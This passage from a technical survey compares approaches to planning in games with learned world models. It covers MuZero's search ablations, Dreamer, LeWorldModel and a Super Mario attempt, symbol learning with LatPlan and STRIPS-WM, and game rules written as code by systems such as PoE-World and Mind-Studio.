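MuZero Reanalyze revisits old games with its latest network to get more training out of them. The DreamerV3 figures come from two comparisons published in 2026, which used a different set of games from MuZero's. At 10 million frames, *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports 254% for its own method and 108% for Rainbow, a well-known method without a world model. At 400,000 frames, the new method in *NASDAQ* (2026) scores 93%. DreamerV3 dates from 2023 and still compares well with newer methods, although each comparison includes only a few rivals and other methods may score higher.

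*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a specially arranged series of easier tasks. Each attempt takes place in a new world, where an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond. All of the DreamerV3 agents found one within 100 million steps of play.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which went further by getting diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a regularly updated overview of the field, Dreamer 4's world model learned from 2,500 hours of video of people playing, along with their recorded key presses and mouse movements. The policy first learned to imitate those players, then improved by reinforcement learning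 inside the model, with rewards specific to Minecraft.

These results show that a neural model can be accurate enough for a policy to practise in, even for a long and complicated task, but not that a planner can search 20 minutes ahead in one. The model produces short stretches of imagined play, and the policy's value estimates carry information about distant rewards back to earlier decisions.

### How much the search adds

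MuZero uses search during training to choose its actions and to set the targets its policy learns from, and again when it plays after training. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban, Ms. Pac-Man and simulated robot control. The table gives the median result, on a scale where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is the full program.

| Where MuZero used its full search | Result |
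|---|---|
| Nowhere (only one step of lookahead, for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Setting training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and playing after training | 100% |

The policy had already gained most of the benefit of search by the end of training. In a separate test, search during play added 7.4 percentage points. Only Go and Acrobot, in which a two-jointed pendulum has to swing upright, improved much. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found something similar in Atari, where results levelled off at about 100 simulations and the trained policy played well with no search.

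More search could even hurt performance. With 625 simulations per decision, the median result fell 4.7 points below normal. Hamrick and colleagues suspected that errors in the model were building up, so they let MuZero search in the real simulator instead. That raised the median by only about 2 points. Ms. Pac-Man scores more than doubled, but searching in the simulator also revealed information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

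They then replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy's recommendations. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. Breadth-first search visits many situations the policy would normally avoid, and the value estimates were evidently unreliable there. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) kept the tree search but removed the policy's guidance from it. Search in the learned model then failed completely in Breakout and Lunar Lander, and in a pole-balancing task it did much worse than search in the real simulator.

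MuZero's model is therefore a poor substitute for the game engine that Baumgarten copied. It works when the search stays close to what the trained policy would do. It also predicts only the reward it was trained on, so it would be of little use for planning toward a new goal, such as collecting coins.

Search matters more when every problem is new and the layout determines the solution. In *Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces*, a planner that searches a learned latent model solved 91% of randomly generated mazes. It solved only 38% without an extra network that identified the action connecting two latent states. Mazes suit this approach because, as in the blocks world, they don't change on their own and each move has a clear result.

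### Errors that add up, and a planner that finds them

If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 90% chance, the model would need to be right 99.9% of the time. Taking fewer, longer steps can help. LeWorldModel covers 25 frames in five predictions. If each were right 99% of the time, the chance of getting all five right would be 0.99⁵, or about 95%, although predicting five frames ahead is harder than predicting one.

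Real errors aren't independent. If the model puts Mario two pixels too far left, the mistake may never matter on flat ground, but at the edge of a gap the model may predict a safe landing when he actually falls, and every later prediction is then wrong. Frequent replanning limits the damage, but it can't help once Mario is falling into the gap.

A planner makes this worse because it chooses the plan with the best predicted score, and a plan can score well because the model is wrong. Suppose that 300 plans would all leave Mario 10 tiles from his goal, and that the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 tile. The planner will choose the plan whose distance the model underestimates most, which will appear to leave him about 7 tiles away but is no better than the others.

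Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens. They compare the problem to adversarial images, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that a classifier labels a tabby cat with 99% confidence. To test a planner, they ran its search once on each problem and tried out the current plan after every round, each time from the same starting position.

The worst results with the cross-entropy method came from DINO-WM on the Wall task, in which the player has to go through a door between two rooms. The plan succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60, while the predicted score kept improving. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier round had solved.

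This affected LeWorldModel less on two of its standard tasks. Its success rate fell from 68% to 64% on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a block, and from 80% to 77% on a two-room navigation task. Seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved along the way, and the other six lost at most 8%.

Limiting the actions to the range in the training data helped on Wall but lowered success on the other two tasks. Tian and colleagues also couldn't reliably spot bad plans from the predictions, which looked as realistic as those for good plans. A small extra network worked better. It takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total of the five actions between them. If that total doesn't match the actions in the plan, the plan gets a penalty. On Wall, this raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% and hardly slowed the search.

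Bad data caused part of the trouble on Wall. The released recordings contained position labels that disagreed with the images, and a model that Tian and colleagues adjusted using corrected labels reached 82%. The original result is therefore a poor guide to how often a carefully trained model would fail, but it does show how efficiently a planner finds a model's faults.

Planners may need less search than they usually do. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the smallest amount that kept success close to its usual level ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the standard amount. LeWorldModel succeeded on 74% of Cube problems with 13.3% of its usual search, and on 71% with all of it. On Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to match a target position, it needed 80%. Searching less can help in real-time games, but the right amount has to be measured for each task.

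### LeMario

*LeMario* (Bai, 2026), a blog post that is partly a postmortem, describes Benjamin Bai's attempt in July 2026 to use LeWorldModel's design on Super Mario Bros. The project is one person's work, so another implementation might do better, but Bai tested the model in stages, which makes the failure unusually easy to follow.

LeMario learned from 737,134 frames of play, about three and a half hours at the console's 60 frames a second, taken from 280 attempts at 32 levels. Each training example has four frames, spaced five frames apart, and a record of which of six buttons were down between them. As in LeWorldModel, the encoder turns each frame into a latent state of 192 numbers, and the predictor estimates the next latent state from the earlier ones and the buttons.

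A low prediction error proves little in Mario because successive frames are so similar that a program could achieve one by always predicting "nothing changes". Bai therefore compared LeMario with that rule on attempts LeMario had not trained on. Bai also gave LeMario the right frames with the wrong buttons to check that it used the button inputs. LeMario passed both tests and predicted five steps ahead better than the simple alternatives.

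Planning also worked for nearby goals. Given an image of the goal, the planner brought Mario to within two pixels of one target and five of another, without any reward. When Bai moved the goal further into the level, Mario could not reliably jump over the first major obstacle and could not find his way to a single distant goal image.

One likely reason is that the planner's horizon is too short. Five steps cover 25 frames, or 0.4 seconds. On the console, a full jump from a standstill takes 32 frames to reach its highest point, so a five-step plan ends while Mario is still rising. He also needs to start in the right place, clear the obstacle and land.

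The planner must then use the score to choose the best of these unfinished futures. If the goal is half a level away, none of them resembles the goal image. If that image shows Mario standing, a future in which he is stuck on the ground in front of a pipe may well be closer to it than one in which he is in mid-air and about to clear the pipe. The latent state can also reflect enemies, scenery and the clock, since these all help to predict the next frame. Small differences in them may affect the score more than whether Mario can now get further, which is what matters.

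A* had the same problem when it had to stop mid-level, but Baumgarten gave it an estimate of the time Mario still needed. MuZero uses its learned value for the same purpose. LeMario had only the distance between two vectors, and its training did not make that distance match the number of steps between two places.

Other work on LeWorldModel supports this explanation. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that two states can be close together in latent space even when no short sequence of actions connects them. For example, two positions on opposite sides of a wall can look almost identical. The researchers trained the model to predict several steps ahead and to judge whether it could reach one state from another in a given number of steps. Success on Wall rose from 52.8% to 83.6%.

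*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) describes an attempt to plan without search. A network learned to predict almost perfectly which action leads from one latent state to a neighbouring one. The planner then drew a straight line in latent space from the start to the goal and used the network to predict the actions along it. The results were poor because the points on such a line need not be states that the task can pass through.

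LeWorldModel's results are consistent with LeMario's. In Maes and colleagues' tests, each goal was a frame from 25 steps later in the same recording, so a single plan could always reach it. The whole scene was visible in tasks such as Push-T, and the training data for that task came from 20,000 expert attempts. LeMario succeeded on nearby goals, which resemble the goals in those tests. Its distant goals were a new and harder problem, and Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons as a limitation.

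The two-room task also shows that a model can contain the right information and still plan badly. A simple probe could read the player's position from LeWorldModel's latent state with a correlation of 0.996, as high as for PLDM, but PLDM reached more of its goals.

Planning over longer distances has become easier since then, but it is still difficult. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to predict latent states and to propose actions, so the planner starts from sensible suggestions instead of random ones. The planner reached 46.2% of goals 100 steps away, compared with 10.9% for earlier models of this type. If each step were one frame, 100 steps would be less than two seconds of Mario at the console's frame rate.

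Changing only the planner can also help. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang) reports that planners often score the end of a plan but carry out only the beginning. On Push-T and the two-room task, scoring the part that the planner would carry out fixed the problem. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) found that adding intermediate goals, another obvious remedy, doesn't automatically improve LeWorldModel's results.

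A person can also write the missing part. *JEPA Arcade*, a hobby project, uses a similar model to play Atari games such as Pong. A small probe extracts the game state from the predicted latent state, and a hand-written policy chooses each action.

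## Can a planner's symbols be learned from images?

Several systems have learned facts and operators from images well enough for a planner to use them. One of them, STRIPS-WM (2026), learned nine facts from images of a three-block world and then solved every test problem. But these systems learned from puzzles and tabletop tasks in which each recorded action was a complete move, such as picking up a block. In Super Mario, a button press is a much smaller step, and its effect depends on how Mario is already moving.

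### What makes a fact useful

A classical planner needs a short list of true-or-false facts, chosen so that each action changes the same facts every time. Moving block C to the table always makes On(C, Table) true, but which pixels change depends on where C was, where it ends up and how the light falls. The facts must also determine which actions are possible.

If the list leaves out something important, two different situations get the same description, and the planner will use an action where it can't work. Including irrelevant details gives one situation many descriptions, which the planner treats as separate states.

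### LatPlan: a picture as a row of bits

Asai and Fukunaga (2017) introduced LatPlan in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*. It learns from pairs of images that show a scene before and after one unlabeled move. Like the Atari planner with learned features, it uses an autoencoder to turn each image into a row of bits. Each bit serves as a fact.

Suppose the code is 0011 before a move and 0101 after it. The operator's effects are then to make the second bit true and the third false. The simplest version of LatPlan uses the whole first code as the precondition, so the operator works only in that exact state, and the planner can only repeat observed moves.

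Asai and Muise (2020), in *Learning Neural-Symbolic Descriptive Planning Models via Cube-Space Priors*, and Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper with the same main title as the first, made the operators more general. The 2021 version trains several networks together:

- The autoencoder chooses the bits.
- A second network sorts the image pairs into numbered actions.
- A third predicts the bits after each action. It must use the same effects for an action whatever the starting state.
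- A fourth works backwards from the later image to the earlier one, to learn what each action requires.

Training the networks together allows the meaning of the bits to change until the actions have fixed effects. LatPlan then writes a PDDL file. The user supplies a start image and a goal image, Fast Downward finds a plan, and the autoencoder produces an image of each step.

Asai and colleagues tested LatPlan on 280 problems from picture versions of the blocks world, Sokoban, sliding-tile puzzles and Lights Out. With the best of the four search methods they tried, Fast Downward found 270 plans, of which 256 were valid. The other 14 followed the learned operators correctly but didn't work in the real puzzle. These figures use the training settings that gave the best results for each puzzle, so settings chosen in advance would probably do worse.

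The learned operators are very different from those a person would write. For the blocks world, LatPlan produced 2,366 operators and 100 facts, and a typical move changed about 24 facts. Even so, the planner's standard estimates of the distance to the goal greatly reduced the number of states it had to examine, an advantage that simulators and ordinary neural world models don't offer.

### Bits that flip for no reason

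An autoencoder often has more bits than it needs. The spare ones carry no information, so a little noise in the image can flip them from true to false. This doesn't affect the rebuilt picture, because the network learns to ignore those bits, but the planner treats two states that differ only in a spare bit as different states.

With ten spare bits, one arrangement of blocks could have 1,024 different codes, so the planner may search the same arrangement many times. It may also fail to find a plan, because the goal is a complete code, including the spare bits. If a spare bit is true in the goal's code and no action can make it true, the planner can put every block in the right place without reaching the goal.

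Asai and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising true bits during training, so that a bit stays false unless there is good evidence in the image for making it true. This raised the number of valid plans from 32 to 39 out of 40 in Sokoban, but only from 248 to 256 out of 280 overall. Results were slightly worse on blocks-world images with added noise.

Stable bits can also make planning fail if they record details irrelevant to the goal. LatPlan has to reconstruct the whole image from its bits, so on a Mario screen it would need bits for the clouds, the score and the clock. If the goal image showed 300 on the clock and Mario had only 250 left, no plan could reach a state that matched it.

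A network can struggle to learn details that rarely appear in its training images. LatPlan did badly on a version of the Towers of Hanoi with only 256 states. Asai and colleagues suggest this was partly because the smallest disk rarely appeared near the top of the image, so the network had few examples of it there to learn from.

### STRIPS-WM: finding facts that explain the actions

Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, start from what the actions do and don't try to redraw the image. Their training data consist of an image, the number of the action that followed, and the next image. The program doesn't know what any action number means. It works in three stages:

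1. **Group the images into states.** An encoder gives each image a short code. One network predicts the next code from the current code and the action. Another works out the action from the two codes, which discourages the encoder from giving every image the same code. Images with the same code count as one state, and the recorded actions link the states into a graph.
2. **Find facts and operators.** A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, decides which facts are true in each state and what each action requires and changes. The operators must allow every recorded action and, as far as possible, produce the recorded result. They should also rule out actions that nobody recorded in a given state. Among the solutions that fit best, the solver prefers those with fewer effects and then those with fewer preconditions.
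3. **Read the facts from new images.** A classifier learns to predict the solver's facts from a picture. Given a start image and a goal image, the program reads both and runs a breadth-first search with the learned operators.

The three-block world has identical blocks and three places to stack them. There are 10 ways to arrange all three blocks and 6 ways to arrange two while the robot holds the third, which makes 16 states. Each of the nine possible block positions has one action for picking up and one for putting down, which makes 18 actions. From 5,000 recorded actions, STRIPS-WM found all 16 states and described them with nine facts, named b0 to b8. Three of the learned operators look like this:

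| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| place7 | b4 true; b2 and b8 false | b8 | – |
| pick7 | b8 true | – | b8 |
| pick4 | b2 and b4 true | – | b2, b4 |

Tracing all 18 operators shows that b8 is true only when all three blocks are in one particular stack. The fact b2 has no such simple meaning. When all three blocks are down, b2 is true if the first stack has two blocks and the second has one, but false if the numbers are reversed. The solver chose b2 because it helps give the actions fixed effects, and b2 didn't have to make sense to a person.

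Ajith and Chamzas also tested a table-setting task with five objects and seven places to put them, first in simulation and then with real photographs.

| Task | Actions | Recorded transitions | True states in the data | Learned states | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 18 | 5,000 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Table, simulated | 70 | 12,000 | 101 | 101 | 35 |
| Table, photographs | 64 | 3,000 | 71 | 71 | 35 |

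In the photograph task, the first stage split the 71 states into 111 groups, and the solver correctly merged the groups. STRIPS-WM solved every test problem in the three-block world and the photograph task, but in the simulated table task it solved fewer problems as the plans got longer.

The solver had to rule out actions missing from the data. If it is given only successful actions, a model with no preconditions can account for all of them. When Ajith and Chamzas stopped requiring the solver to rule out unrecorded actions, it reduced both table tasks to two states, and planning success fell to zero.

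In the comparison, LatPlan received the same block images and a label for each action. It distinguished only 13 states and solved 67 of 600 problems. Passing those 13 states to STRIPS-WM's solver raised the total to 113. Better operators therefore helped, but they couldn't restore distinctions between states that LatPlan had lost. LatPlan had done much better on the blocks-world images in its own paper, so its results evidently depend heavily on the data and the training.

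### What the perfect scores leave out

If each place holds one object and the robot can hold one more, the table task has 6,720 possible arrangements. The simulated data covered 101 of them, or about 1.5%, and the test problems came from those 101. In one example, the program needed 20 actions for a task that should take four, because the data didn't include one of the arrangements on the short route.

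Ajith and Chamzas then had a simulated robot arm carry out the plans. If it dropped an object or put it in the wrong place, the program could take a new picture and plan again, as long as the new arrangement was one of the 101 states. If an object landed between two places, the classifier's readings became unreliable, and the program could not recover in any test.

STRIPS-WM also assumes that an action always has the same result, and it learns a separate operator for each object and place. A new cup would require new data, whereas the hand-written blocks-world operators work for any number of blocks. LatPlan has the same weakness and has to be retrained from scratch when a block is added. Bonet and Geffner showed in *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning* (2019) that a solver can find general operators with variables, but they gave it a complete graph of the states of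 a small problem instead of images.

### Asking a vision-language model for facts

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can propose facts in ordinary words. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give such a model pictures from a few demonstrations, along with the names of the objects and skills. The model might propose that no objects are on top of the table. The program replaces the table with a variable so that the fact can apply to any surface. It then uses the model to judge whether each proposed fact is true in each picture. Finally, a search selects a small set of facts that makes planning efficient.

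In one test by Athalye and colleagues, a robot learned from six demonstrations in which a person either wiped a table or threw something away. In a different room, it then planned how to get an eraser out of a bin, clear an obstacle, wipe the table and put the eraser back. This goes much further beyond the training data than STRIPS-WM can. But the researchers supplied the robot's skills, descriptions of the objects and the facts used to state the goals.

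*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with no facts. The robot tries out its skills and records which attempts succeed. Suppose it stacks one object successfully and fails with another, although its current operators predict success both times. The program shows a vision-language model both attempts and asks for a fact that distinguishes them. The program keeps the new fact only if it helps explain the other recorded attempts.

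Related systems differ mainly in where their evidence comes from. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) also invents facts while the robot is acting, and reports that its method generalised better than the alternatives in five simulated settings. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) has language models guess preconditions and effects, try out plans, and revise the guesses when a plan fails. If the robot lacks a skill, the system in *TANDEM* (2026) invents an operator for that skill, and a person carries out the step by remote control.

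All these methods depend on reading the picture correctly. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) points out that planners that use vision-language models typically accept one reading of an image and ignore other plausible ones. If a model judged each of 35 facts correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole description right only about 70% of the time.

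### Supplying the rules and learning to see

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, October 2026) instead has a person name the facts and write all the rules, while a network learns only to recognise the facts in an image. The tests used small grid worlds with facts such as "the agent is in this cell" and "there is lava in that one".

Each recorded attempt has only a few labels, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, and none for individual cells. The rules supply the rest of the training signal. For example, if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right. The network could also satisfy that rule by predicting that no cell contains the agent, so Andreoni and colleagues changed the training to prevent this.

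The network learned to recognise the facts almost perfectly, even from 50 attempts. Predictions stayed accurate over long sequences because the rules contained no errors to build up. In one test, Andreoni and colleagues introduced a door that opened and closed at every step. They replaced the relevant rules without retraining the network, and the program solved 94.9% of the problems, compared with 7.2% for LeWorldModel.

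LeWorldModel had to learn the rules from data and had no way to receive the new ones, so the comparison mainly shows how valuable correct rules are. The program also plans by using gradients to adjust its actions step by step, without a classical planner. With this method, nobody would have to label every frame of Mario, but someone would still have to write the game's rules or have a program learn them as code.

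| Method | What people supply | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| LatPlan | Images before and after each move | Facts, actions and operators |
| STRIPS-WM | The same, with action numbers | Facts and operators |
| Athalye and colleagues | Skills, objects, goal facts and demonstrations | More facts, and operators |
| Yang and colleagues | Skills and types of object | Facts and operators |
| Andreoni and colleagues | Named facts, complete rules and a few labels per attempt | How to recognise the facts |

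### How much there would be to discover in Mario

A level 4,096 pixels long and 240 high has 3,840 tile positions. Mario can be in any of three forms, and ten enemies can each be alive or dead. That gives up to 12 million combinations, even without his speed or the enemies' positions. STRIPS-WM's solver must assign a value to every fact in every state. With 35 facts, that is about 3,500 values for the simulated table and more than 400 million for this simplified Mario level.

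Facts with variables would avoid most of this work. One fact, Alive(x), covers every enemy, and On(Mario, p) covers every platform. A vision-language model could probably propose both from a few screenshots. It would have more trouble with a fact for whether a platform is within reach at Mario's current speed. If Mario jumps twice from the same ledge and reaches the platform only once, the two starting images may look the same, so the model would have to judge his speed quite accurately from several frames.

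Moving enemies add another difficulty. *ExoPredicator* (2025) learns abstract models of worlds that change by themselves, but it simplifies the problem of reading facts from images.

Whether there are facts that actions change in fixed ways depends on what counts as an action. *Learning to Plan from Raw Data in Grid-based Games* (Dittadi, Bolander and Winther, 2018) describes a program that treats each key press in Sokoban as an action. Given the player's position, the program learned how each key changes the 5 by 5 squares around the player. After training on one level, it could plan in new ones. This works because a key press in Sokoban moves the player by one whole square or not at all, and changes nothing outside those nearby squares.

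In Mario, the same button would need a different operator for each speed. An early version of LatPlan had a similar problem. Its network could learn effects that depended on the state in complicated ways, but translating what it had learned into PDDL produced a file too large for modern planners.

A complete jump, like the hand-written JumpTo operator, comes much closer to having a fixed effect, but someone would first have to divide the play into jumps, because a recording of Mario doesn't mark where one move ends and the next begins. LatPlan discovers its own actions, but only from image pairs that already show one complete move, and the robots in the other studies had their skills from the start. If Mario misses a platform, he is in much the same position as a cup dropped between two places on the table, except that he keeps falling while the program works out where he is.

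## Can a game's rules be learned as a program and then searched?

In 2017, a program learned if-then rules for the first level of Super Mario Bros. from a video of someone playing it. Newer systems use language models to write the rules as Python code. One of them learned enough about an Atari game from less than a minute of play to plan a route to a key. Learned code needs much less recorded play than a neural world model, and people can read and correct it. But most of these systems take a list of objects as input rather than the screen image, and they often get exact positions wrong, which is a problem in Super Mario because jumps depend on them.

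### Propose, test, repair

Most of the systems use some version of this loop:

1. Record some play as a series of transitions. Each consists of a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. Propose rules, written as code, that turn the earlier state into the later one. For example, a rule might set Mario's sideways speed to zero when his right side touches a pipe.
3. Run the code on transitions left out of step 2. A program that merely stored every recorded frame would be perfect on its own recording and useless anywhere else.
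4. Where a prediction is wrong, add, change or delete a rule, then test again.
5. Search the program for a plan and try it in the real game. If something unexpected happens, go back to step 2.

Learning a game's rules as a program produces a simulator with readable source code. If the simulated gravity is too weak, someone can find the line responsible and change it, whereas a neural world model has no such line.

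### If-then rules from a Mario video

In *Game Engine Learning from Video*, Guzdial, Li and Riedl (2017) started with a video and a fan-made sheet of the game's sprites, the small images that make up Mario, the enemies and the scenery. Image-matching software found the sprites in each frame. Hand-written functions then turned the results into seven types of fact, including each sprite's position, speed and distance from other sprites.

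The program begins with no rules, so it predicts that nothing will change. When a prediction doesn't match the next frame, it searches for a better set of rules by making four kinds of change:

- **Add a rule.** The effect is a change in one fact, such as Mario's speed going from 0 to 5. The conditions are all the other facts in the frame.
- **Drop conditions.** The first rule for walking right might require a cloud above Mario and a bush to his left. If he later walks right without them, the program keeps only the conditions that both frames share.
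- **Extend a rule to another sprite.** Several kinds of enemy disappear when Mario lands on them, so one rule can cover them all.
- **Make a rule optional.** The video doesn't show which buttons the player pressed, so the program marks some changes as the player's choice.

After each repair, the program returns to the first frame to check that the new rules still explain every frame processed so far. This can take up to two weeks for one level on a 2013 iMac.

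The rules came from 1,569 frames of a player rushing through Level 1-1. On a video of a different player, who explored the level, the rules predicted the next frame better than a neural network trained on the same frames, and better than always predicting no change. Guzdial and colleagues then used the rules to give a reinforcement learning program a head start on a copy of the level. It reached the end sooner than a program without the rules, and the researchers found no significant difference between it and a program that had the real game engine.

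That was a fairly easy test, because the program used the rules only to look one step ahead before it began practising. The rules also leave out death, as FF's relaxed estimate does, so a longer search would not rule out a route through a pit.

*Finite Automata Extraction* (Goel, Guzdial and Sarkar, 2025) removed the need for a sprite sheet. A neural network learns the sprites from the video and turns each frame into a grid with one sprite per cell. A search then builds a short program for each sprite from a few conditions, such as being next to Pac-Man, and a few actions, such as moving toward him.

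Goel and colleagues tested their method on a simplified Pac-Man with one ghost on an 8 by 8 map. It learned that the ghost chases Pac-Man and turns blue when he eats a power pellet. Its programs averaged 1.75 conditions, compared with 73 for the 2017 method, which never found rules that fit and repeated the previous frame. But Goel and colleagues' method got only two of the four sprites right. Its language could not express random movement, and ordinary pellets were too small for the network to learn.

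In River Raid, an Atari shooting game, the method couldn't learn how the fuel tanks move, because a tank covered two grid cells in some frames and three in others. Mario would cause the same problem, since he moves by fractions of a tile. The researchers also left out the sprite the player controls, so a planner couldn't use these programs to choose actions.

### Learning the shape of a jump

Each of the 2017 rules changes one particular speed into another, so a jump needs a new rule nearly every time Mario's speed changes. A hybrid automaton is more compact because it describes motion with a few modes, each with its own formula, and conditions for switching between them.

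*CHARDA* (Summerville, Osborn and Mateas, 2017) learned the rules of Mario's jump from 63 seconds of play in an emulator. It received the button presses, Mario's position to the nearest pixel and the objects he touched. It fitted simple formulas to every stretch of the recording and chose the combination that fitted best, with a penalty for each extra number it stored. It then looked for events that usually accompanied each switch from one formula to another, such as a button press or a collision.

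They compared the result with a description that fans had worked out from the game's code. That description has 22 modes, because most modes come in three versions that depend on how fast Mario was running when he jumped. If the three versions count as one, there are 8 modes. The program found 7, missing only the difference between hitting a hard block and a soft one.

The missing versions would matter to a planner. A full jump from a standstill starts at 4 pixels per frame and rises about 64 pixels, while one at full speed starts at 5 and rises about 80. The single learned jump rises about 60, so a planner using it would reject a ledge 70 pixels up that Mario could reach with a run-up. The program at first found two of the three jumps separately, but the penalty for complexity made it merge them.

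Summerville and colleagues may have marked the program too harshly on one point. It treated releasing the jump button as an increase in gravity, to about 0.41 pixels per frame per frame. They counted this as an error because their reference describes a drop in speed instead. But SMBPedia, like the program, describes an increase in gravity at that moment, to 112/256, or about 0.44.

A person can also design the modes, so that a program only has to measure the numbers. Summerville, Osborn and colleagues (2017) did this in *Mechanics Automatically Recognized via Interactive Observation* for about 30% of the platform games on Nintendo's console. In each game, a program held the jump button for one frame, then two, and so on up to 120, returning to the same saved position after each jump. It measured only jumps from a standstill.

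### PoE-World: many small programs

Language models can write rules in an ordinary programming language, so nobody has to list the possible conditions and effects in advance. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write hundreds of small Python programs, each covering one regularity. For example, one program might make the player die on touching a skull, and another might set the player's speed when the left button is down.

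The system turns each program's answer into probabilities, with most of the weight on the predicted value, and combines them:

p(next state) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next state)^θᵢ

Here pᵢ is program i's prediction and θᵢ is its weight. Suppose the player walks left into a wall. The program for walking gives moving a 90% chance and standing still 10%. The program for walls reverses these chances and has twice the weight. The products are 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for moving and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for standing still, so the combined model gives standing still a 90% chance. The system chooses the weights that best explain the recorded play, then deletes programs with very low weights.

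PoE-World's input is a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The researchers had to adapt the software that extracts this list for each game, so they tested only Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the system learned from fewer than 1,000 frames, in which the player never scored, and wrote more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes one program for the whole game, wrote fewer than 100 lines, and its program let the player fly.

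With a planner, PoE-World got the first key in 5 of 9 attempts, and in 4 of 9 on a rearranged level for which it had no demonstration. PPO, the method behind many of the Mario policies, never got the key in 20 million steps. But the key is worth only 100 points, and width-based planners with access to the emulator scored thousands. In Pong, PoE-World lost by about 12 points, while PPO eventually won by 17.

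The model predicted the complete next state correctly only 31% of the time on frames from random play. It was still usable, partly because Piriyakulkij and colleagues added learned constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. Without these constraints, accuracy was almost the same, at 30%, but the planner got the key in only 2 of 9 attempts. Evidently some errors harm a plan much more than others, and average accuracy doesn't reflect the difference.

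### OneLife: rules for a world with chance

In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method in a version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game where zombies move partly at random. Their system, OneLife, learns from a single attempt at the game, without rewards or a goal. It receives the complete state as structured text. A language model explores the game, then writes a law for each change it observes.

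Each law has a precondition and an effect, like a STRIPS operator, but the effect is a set of probabilities. Only laws whose preconditions hold contribute to a prediction. Khan and colleagues wrote the state in a general text format because PDDL descriptions became too large. They wrote the laws in Python because language models write it more reliably than the version of PDDL for uncertain effects.

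The model had to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, most of which broke a rule of the game. It ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% with weights set by PoE-World's method and 8.5% for a random model.

The model also had to choose between two hand-written plans in each of three situations, such as fighting zombies at once or making a sword first. It chose correctly all three times, but random guessing would do the same one time in eight, and comparing two finished plans is much easier than finding a plan.

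### Mind-Studio

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) returned to a single program for the whole game, with a fixed order of priority for rules that conflict. It gave a language model a short file about the game and a set of recorded transitions, written as lists of objects. A scoring formula favoured transitions in which something unusual happened, such as an object appearing. Each entry listed only what had changed, so 279 transitions fitted in the space of 17 complete ones.

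The file described the objects, the actions, the goal and the fixed layout, including the coordinates of the walls. Without the file, the main language model's program fell from 46% to 24% accuracy when predicting one step ahead on new play. The researchers also tried sending errors back to the language model for repair, but the gains were inconsistent, so they left that step out of the planning tests.

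Mind-Studio tested a program by holding each possible action for several frames, both in the program and in the real game. A prediction counted as correct only if the player ended up on exactly the same pixel. In Montezuma's Revenge, where each action was held for eight frames, accuracy for the actions the planner chose was 48.7%, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. Over all available actions, it was 25%, compared with 12% for PoE-World. On states from random play, which the program hadn't learned from, accuracy for the recorded action was only 16%, compared with 5% for PoE-World. Mind-Studio's predictions were correct about half the time for left and right but never for the fire button, which makes the player jump.

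A second language model did the planning. At each step, it received the predicted result of every action and chose what to do. The task had eight subgoals, from reaching the first ladder to leaving the room, and the fifth was getting the key. If the player died or went 12 steps without progress, the test software returned the game to the last subgoal reached, which ordinary play doesn't allow.

The table shows how many subgoals each planner reached with each of four sources of predictions. "No program" means the planner's own language model predicted what would happen.

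| Planner | Real game | No program | PoE-World | Mind-Studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Mind-Studio's greater accuracy therefore had no effect on progress in this game, while changing the planner had a large effect. In 56 comparisons between a more accurate and a less accurate source, across all four games in the study, the more accurate source led to a better result in 16, the same result in 28 and a worse result in 12.

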